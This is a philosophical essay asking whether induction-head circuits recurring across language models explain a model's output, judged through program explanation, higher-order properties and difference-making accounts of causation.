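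In every model except the smallest, adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the core's accuracy gap. The core contained many of the heads we would expect for this task, including all 25 heads in the largest model that attended like induction heads.

The tests could have detected separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that required copying from the text and one that required answering from memory. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the rules relied on different components, and the same search and tests detected the difference.

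These results are evidence of recurrence across inputs and repeated searches, not across training runs, because the study did not retrain any Pythia model from another seed. They support the claim that each model copies rare and common words in much the same way, but they don't show whether another run would learn that way of copying.

It also suggests that the circuits within each model are overlapping selections from one mechanism with some interchangeable connections, rather than 75 separate mechanisms across the models. The model may have used several of those connections on a given page, even if the search kept only one.

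### Several realizers or several descriptions

Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation even in a tiny network. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If it had one output and every unit fed every unit in the next layer, it had 18 connections and so 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible selections of them. A computer can check all of these, whereas a language model has far too many possible selections to check.

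The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's answers and then tried to interpret them. Several circuits made no mistakes, and a given circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. More than one algorithm matched perfectly, even when they changed values inside the network and compared the effects with each algorithm's predictions. A single algorithm could also match in several places.

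An even smaller invented network shows how one mechanism can have two interpretations. Its first hidden unit adds the two inputs. Its second subtracts 1 from that sum and turns negative results into 0. The output is the first unit minus twice the second:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

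We could say that the first unit detects whether at least one input is 1, the second detects whether both are, and the output is 1 when only the first condition holds. Or we could say that the first unit already contains the answer, since its value is 1 exactly when the output should be 1, and that the output passes this on. Both descriptions fit all four pairs of inputs, but they describe the same two units, so they do not identify two different realizers.

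Removing the second unit changes the output for 1 and 1 to 2, so the unit was needed and the output was not merely passing on an answer. Méloux and colleagues show that interventions don't always distinguish between explanations so clearly.

Different circuits aren't always different realizers. A working circuit will still work if we add an idle connection to it, so the number of successful circuits can exceed the number of mechanisms. The case for two realizers is stronger if the circuits share no parts and each can produce the behaviour without the other. Even then, we would have to examine the model with both circuits intact to see which of them produced the behaviour.

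Some of this multiplicity is harmless to a program explanation. If one algorithm matches the network in several places, we may not know which place produced the output, but we can still say that some circuit in the network carries out the algorithm. A bigger problem arises if two different algorithms match equally well. We then have no more reason to attribute the network's answer of 1 to the first algorithm than to the second.

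Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might accept several explanations as long as each helps us predict or control the network. But when we claim universality, our choice of algorithm affects what we say the networks have in common. Suppose a team finds that one algorithm matches all 50 of its training runs. If a rival algorithm also matches all 50, the team has found something the runs share, but hasn't yet shown that it is the first algorithm rather than the second.

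## Objections to the program reading

Even if a team knew which algorithm all 50 of its models used, philosophers would still disagree about whether this helps to explain what any one of them did. Jackson and Pettit claim that a property that programs for an effect is causally relevant to it, and that citing the property explains the effect. For model A, the property is containing an induction head and the effect is "Quimby". A critic could show that the property isn't causally relevant without showing that the researcher's reply is uninformative, or could accept that the property is causally relevant but deny that the reply explains anything.

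### Passing the invariance test

Some philosophers object that passing the invariance test, in which we vary a property's realizer, is neither sufficient nor necessary for the property to be causally relevant.

*Playing Pong with the Mind?* applies the program model to the early computer game Pong, in which players hit a dot back and forth across a screen, and argues that the model implies causation even where one event is intuitively only a by-product. We can fill in the details. The dot touches a player's bar and then moves away, so the contact seems to cause the rebound. But the computer works out the dot's path from numbers in its memory, and nothing on the screen affects those numbers, so the game would carry on in the same way with the screen unplugged. Yet a rebound follows whenever the dot touches the bar, whichever pixels light up.

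A language model could contain a similarly irrelevant part. Suppose that A has an induction head and also an idle head, which attends to the earlier "Quimby" but whose output doesn't affect any later layer. If we vary the idle head's weights but keep it a head of this kind, A still writes "Quimby" every time, because the induction head still works. The property of containing such an idle head passes the invariance test because the idle head has no effect on what A writes.

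Jackson and Pettit can reply that invariance alone was never supposed to be enough. A programming property must ensure the presence of something that *produces* the effect, and Pettit's later definition requires the actual realizer to give rise to the effect, which neither the pixels nor the idle head does. This answers the objection, but it also means that a team that finds the same kind of head in 50 models has no grounds for citing it until they show that it contributes to the word.

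A property can also pass the test while including an irrelevant detail. Any model that contains an induction head and finished training on a Tuesday will complete the name, and the realizer includes an efficacious head. Pettit can say that this combined property programs for the word but does not make a difference to it, since a model that finished on a Wednesday would also have completed the name. The layer number in "containing an induction head in layer five" is irrelevant in the same way, but it is easier to mistake for a relevant detail.

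A relevant property might fail the test. On a page of 1,000 tokens, a head that gives the match a score of 6 puts only about 29% of its attention on "Quimby", while a score of 9.1 would put about 90% there. Suppose that A's head gives the match 9.1, that most induction heads would give it about 6, and that 29% of the attention isn't enough to produce the word. A would then usually fail with a different induction head, so containing one doesn't make "Quimby" probable. But A still got the name right partly because it has an induction head, just as smoking can cause someone's lung cancer although most smokers never develop it.

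The best reply is to cite a narrower property, such as "containing an induction head that gives a match a score of at least 9". Any such head would find "Quimby" on this page. Researchers can measure the score on other texts, so the narrower property is still informative. The property "containing an induction head good enough for this page" would pass the test by definition and would be as uninformative as fragility. If no measurable property passes, we should probably stop requiring causally relevant properties to pass the test. We could still say that A's induction head is part of the explanation.

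### Higher levels and higher orders

Bliss and Fernández argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that Jackson and Pettit's account can show that explanations citing *higher-level* properties are autonomous, but can't show this for most explanations citing *higher-order* properties. An explanation is autonomous, roughly, if a complete physical description would not make it redundant. If Bliss and Fernández are right, their objection threatens the claim that universality explains model behaviour, as well as the claim that it is causally relevant.

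In their earlier paper *Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties*, Bliss and Fernández (2008) take the distinction between levels and orders from Jaegwon Kim. On their account, levels depend on parts and wholes. Molecules are parts of the water, so the water's temperature is at a higher level than the momentum of a molecule. Orders depend on realization, and a higher-order property belongs to the same thing as its realizer. Suppose being in pain is having some state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes wincing. The person in pain then also has the particular state that plays this role, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres.

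Bliss and Fernández point out that philosophers use "second-order property" in three senses. The role of finding and copying a repeated word illustrates them. In the first sense, the term refers to whatever plays the role in A, which is having this particular head with these weights, and B lacks that property. In the second, it refers to playing the role, which is a property of the head and not the model. In the third, it refers to having *some* head that plays the role, which is true of both A and B. Bliss and Fernández say the third sense best explains how the same property can have different realizers, but makes it hard to defend the property's causal efficacy.

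"Containing some circuit that carries out C" is higher-order in this last sense, though it is easily mistaken for a higher-level property because a circuit is part of a model. A related property, "having this previous-token head and this induction head, connected in this way", is higher-level. Kim calls such properties *micro-based*, since a thing has them by having certain parts with certain properties in a certain arrangement. But A's micro-based property is specific to A. To describe what A and B share, we have to say that each has *some* such heads, which makes the shared property higher-order.

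Among Jackson and Pettit's own examples, "having some atoms that decay" and fragility are higher-order properties, but the temperature of the water in the flask and the squareness of the peg are higher-level. Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond Program Explanation*, set the flask and the peg aside because neither is a case of a higher-order property programming for its realizer. The two examples that make program explanation most attractive therefore support the explanation of A less than they seem to.

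For example, someone who reads the temperature of water in a flask from a thermometer can use physics to conclude that the water contains molecules fast enough to crack the flask. The property "containing some molecules fast enough to crack the flask" also ensures that there are such molecules, but only because of what the words mean. To find out whether the water has this property, we need to know its temperature or something about its molecules.

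Researchers have no equivalent of the thermometer for induction heads. They know of no measurement of the whole model, apart from its behaviour, that guarantees such a head is present, so they have to look for the head itself. In networks that add on a clock, the circular arrangement of the activations may be more like a temperature, because it involves many neurons at once and researchers can find it before working out what the later layers do with it. Bliss and Fernández's objection therefore threatens explanations that cite induction heads more than it threatens those that cite the circle.

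*Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* (Beebee 2017) gives a separate reason to doubt that higher-order properties are causally relevant. Beebee defines a *letter-maker* as anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. An animal called Fang wanders across her desk in search of affection and stands on the K key, which makes him a letter-maker. If he hadn't been one, no "k" would have appeared. But his paw on the key already accounts for the letter, and Beebee argues that treating his being a letter-maker as relevant too counts the same thing twice. She thinks the problem arises for any property defined by its typical causes and effects, including pain on the view just described.

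The property of containing an induction head has this problem if we define the head by the word it makes the model write. Defining the head by its two operations reduces the problem, because what the later layers do with the copied word is then a separate question.

Beebee's objection threatens only the causal relevance of program properties. She argues that a property without causal relevance can still be useful and non-redundant in explanations, and that the events themselves still have effects. In A, the activity of the head on this page would still cause the word "Quimby". Jackson and Pettit could still claim that program properties explain if they gave up the assumption that a causal explanation has to *cite* a causally relevant property. They could say that "A contains an induction head" gives information about the cause of the word without naming that cause.

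### Ensuring without causing

On the program account, containing an induction head ensures that something will produce "Quimby" but doesn't itself produce it. The Macdonalds find this kind of ensuring mysterious. If A's containing an induction head and A's containing this particular head are separate states, then presumably one could ensure the other only by causing it.

The Macdonalds add that many theories of causation would count the higher-order property as a cause. Roughly, James Woodward's theory holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Removing every induction head from A is an intervention on the property of containing one. If A then fails to write "Quimby", the property was a cause by this standard. The Macdonalds suspect that Pettit denies this mainly to avoid saying that the word has two complete causes.

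The Macdonalds also criticize Pettit's appeal to design. Pettit thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if every brain state that could realize a given belief happened to produce suitable actions, so he assumes that evolution and culture designed us that way. They object that selection works through the effects of what it selects, so the belief must have effects. Training is the reason heads in successful models fit the layers that use them, so the same objection would apply to it. But training changes particular weights in each model only according to their effect on the loss, so an induction head can develop even if containing one has no further effect of its own.

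The Macdonalds propose instead that one event can be an instance of two properties. A red box is also coloured, but nobody thinks it contains separate instances of red and colour. Likewise, the activity of A's head on this page would be an instance both of using this head and of using some induction head. Since that single event caused "Quimby", the shared property is as efficacious as the particular one, and no mysterious ensuring is needed.

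Pettit objected in 1993 that this idea makes a belief causally relevant for the wrong reason. If a belief is relevant only because it is identical to a certain neural state, it is relevant because of its neural properties and not because it is that belief. A critic could similarly say that the Macdonalds make the induction head relevant because of its particular weights. The event in A is also an instance of happening on a certain chip. On their view, that property is efficacious too, but it explains nothing.

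They reply that Pettit has confused efficacy with relevance. Efficacy belongs to events, and only some properties of an efficacious event are relevant to a given effect. In their example, a window shatters when something weighing at least 5 pounds hits it, and someone breaks it with a 7-pound rock. The rock's weighing over 5 pounds is relevant, but its weighing over 2 pounds is not, although both properties have the same instance. They say this is because some other rocks weighing over 2 pounds would not have shattered the window.

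This reason is very close to the invariance test. The Macdonalds would largely agree with Jackson and Pettit about which properties are relevant, and they too could cite the induction head and ignore the chip. Their objection therefore doesn't threaten the claim that containing an induction head explains the model's behaviour. If they are right, that property has a stronger causal status than the program account gives it.

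As for the mystery, the meaning of "some" ensures that if some atoms decayed, particular atoms did, so no process has to connect the two. The Macdonalds accept that one property can ensure another in this way, but think this makes most sense if the two have a single instance. Jackson and Pettit could accept that too if they stopped saying that the higher-order property is never efficacious.

### Whether the head is the cause

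The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies also think that higher-level properties can be causes, but for a different reason. As Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, explains, they count x as making a difference to y if two conditions hold:

1. If x occurred, y would occur.
2. If x did not occur, y would not occur.

The first condition has to hold in the actual situation and in very similar ones. Suppose you wave for a taxi. If you hadn't intended to, you wouldn't have waved, so your intention made a difference. But if your brain hadn't been in that exact state, it would have been in a slightly different one that realized the same intention, and you would still have waved. List and Menzies conclude that the intention was a cause of the waving and the exact brain state was not.

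Now suppose that A has an induction head and an idle backup of the same kind, so that it fails to write "Quimby" only if researchers remove both. The two accounts interpret this result differently:

| | List and Menzies | Jackson and Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| The first head's activity | Not a cause, because A would have written "Quimby" without it | Efficacious, because it raised the word's logit |
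| Containing at least one induction head | A cause, because without one A would not have written "Quimby" | Programs for the word and makes a difference to it, but is not efficacious |

Pettit answers difference-making accounts by saying that a difference-maker is a special kind of programming property. He can therefore accept what List and Menzies say about the shared property and still call the first head efficacious. In this example, the two sides disagree about the head but would cite the same property to explain the word.

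The two accounts disagree about the shared property itself if A has a different kind of backup. Suppose A can also complete names from a running table of which word has followed which, and still writes "Quimby" without either induction head. On List and Menzies' account, containing an induction head is then not a cause. The cause would have to be something broader, such as having some way to look up what followed a name. On the program account, the induction head produced this "Quimby", and containing one still programmed for it. List and Menzies' answer is more useful to someone who wants to stop A from completing names, but it does not identify which method A used on this page.

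Jäger objects that the second condition lets in too many causes. Sophie is a pigeon who pecks at all and only red things. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and take one out at random. They draw the crimson disk, and Sophie pecks. She seems to have pecked because the disk was red, not because it was crimson. But if the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, and she wouldn't have pecked. Being crimson therefore counts as a difference-maker on List and Menzies' account, alongside being red.

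Whether a component seems to make a difference can depend on which experiment researchers choose, as well as on what the model contains. Suppose that a model, A, has completed the name "Quimby" using its only induction head, and has no backup. If researchers ablate that head, A fails to complete the name, so the head seems to make a difference. If they instead retrain the model from another seed, they will probably get a different induction head, and the new model will still complete the name, so the original head seems not to matter. But both experiments concern the same "Quimby", which A has already written, and neither can change what caused it.

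To remedy this, Jäger proposes adding that a cause must be *required* for its effect. To test a candidate cause, we suppose that something it guarantees had occurred without it. If the candidate is required, the effect would then be absent. Being crimson guarantees being red, but Sophie would have pecked at a red disk that wasn't crimson, so being crimson is not required. Likewise, the presence of A's particular head guarantees that A contains an induction head, but A would have written "Quimby" with a different induction head, so the particular head is not required, whichever experiment the researchers choose.

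The remedy needs an exception. Being red also guarantees "being red or having a worm attached", and Sophie would peck at a worm on a blue disk, so being red would not be required either. Jäger therefore ignores *badly disjunctive* events, which are, roughly, arbitrary combinations of more natural ones. The same problem arises with "containing an induction head or a running table". We can ignore this property if it just lists two unrelated methods, and containing an induction head can still be the cause. But if the two methods are versions of one natural kind of mechanism, the broader property is the cause instead. Which property is the cause therefore depends on how we sort circuits into types, as the choice between strong and weak universality often does.

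List and Menzies, like Jäger, want a cause to contain the right amount of detail for its effect, which philosophers call *proportionality*. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) argues that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous, and that *specificity* is much more informative. A cause is specific, roughly, if changing it in different ways changes the effect in different ways. For example, a radio's tuning dial is specific to what we hear, unlike its on-off switch.

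Containing an induction head and containing A's particular head are both like the switch, because both are true of A whether the page is about Quimby or Dursley. Where the head attends determines the word, and B's head can attend to the same place. Specificity therefore gives us a reason to mention what the head did on the page, but not to prefer A's particular head to the property that A and B share.

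### Explaining or only classifying

A *mechanist*, who thinks that we explain something by describing the mechanism that produced it, may accept that containing an induction head is causally relevant and still deny that it explains "Quimby". The explanations described in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* follow the causal process from end to end, but "A contains an induction head" does not. The mechanist can say that it only identifies the type of mechanism to expect, as "it has a diesel engine" does for a car, and that the explanation is the circuit that researchers find in A.

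The type can also leave out things that matter. For example, Adam Scherlis's test suggested that real induction heads do more than follow the textbook rule. A full description of the circuit in A would include the rest of what its head does, but the shared property omits it.

But some details of the circuit in A make no difference, and a description of the circuit does not by itself identify them. Suppose the induction head's query is (2, 1) and the key for "Quimby" is (3, 0), which gives a score of 6. If we double all the weights that produce the head's queries and halve all those that produce its keys, the query becomes (4, 2) and the key (1.5, 0), and the score is still 6. The scores at all other positions are also unchanged, so the head attends exactly as before. Someone who knew only the original weights and each step of the calculation could wrongly think that A needed those values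 to write "Quimby".

The mechanist can reply that anyone with the full circuit could work this out by recalculating the scores with other weights. They could, but only by considering alternatives to the actual circuit, as the physicist does with the flask. They would therefore reach the program explanation indirectly.

Mechanists themselves often leave out such details. A diagram of logic gates can explain how a calculator adds without showing whether the gates are transistors or relays, and many machines share the mechanism it describes. A mechanist who accepts the diagram has no general reason to reject an explanation of A that describes an induction head's two operations but leaves out its weights. The term "induction head" alone explains "Quimby" only to someone who already knows those operations.

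The mechanist is right, though, about a team that finds an induction head in each of 50 models but never swaps the head within one model. The team has classified 50 mechanisms, each of which may explain what its own model does, but it has not shown that model A would still have written "Quimby" with a different head.
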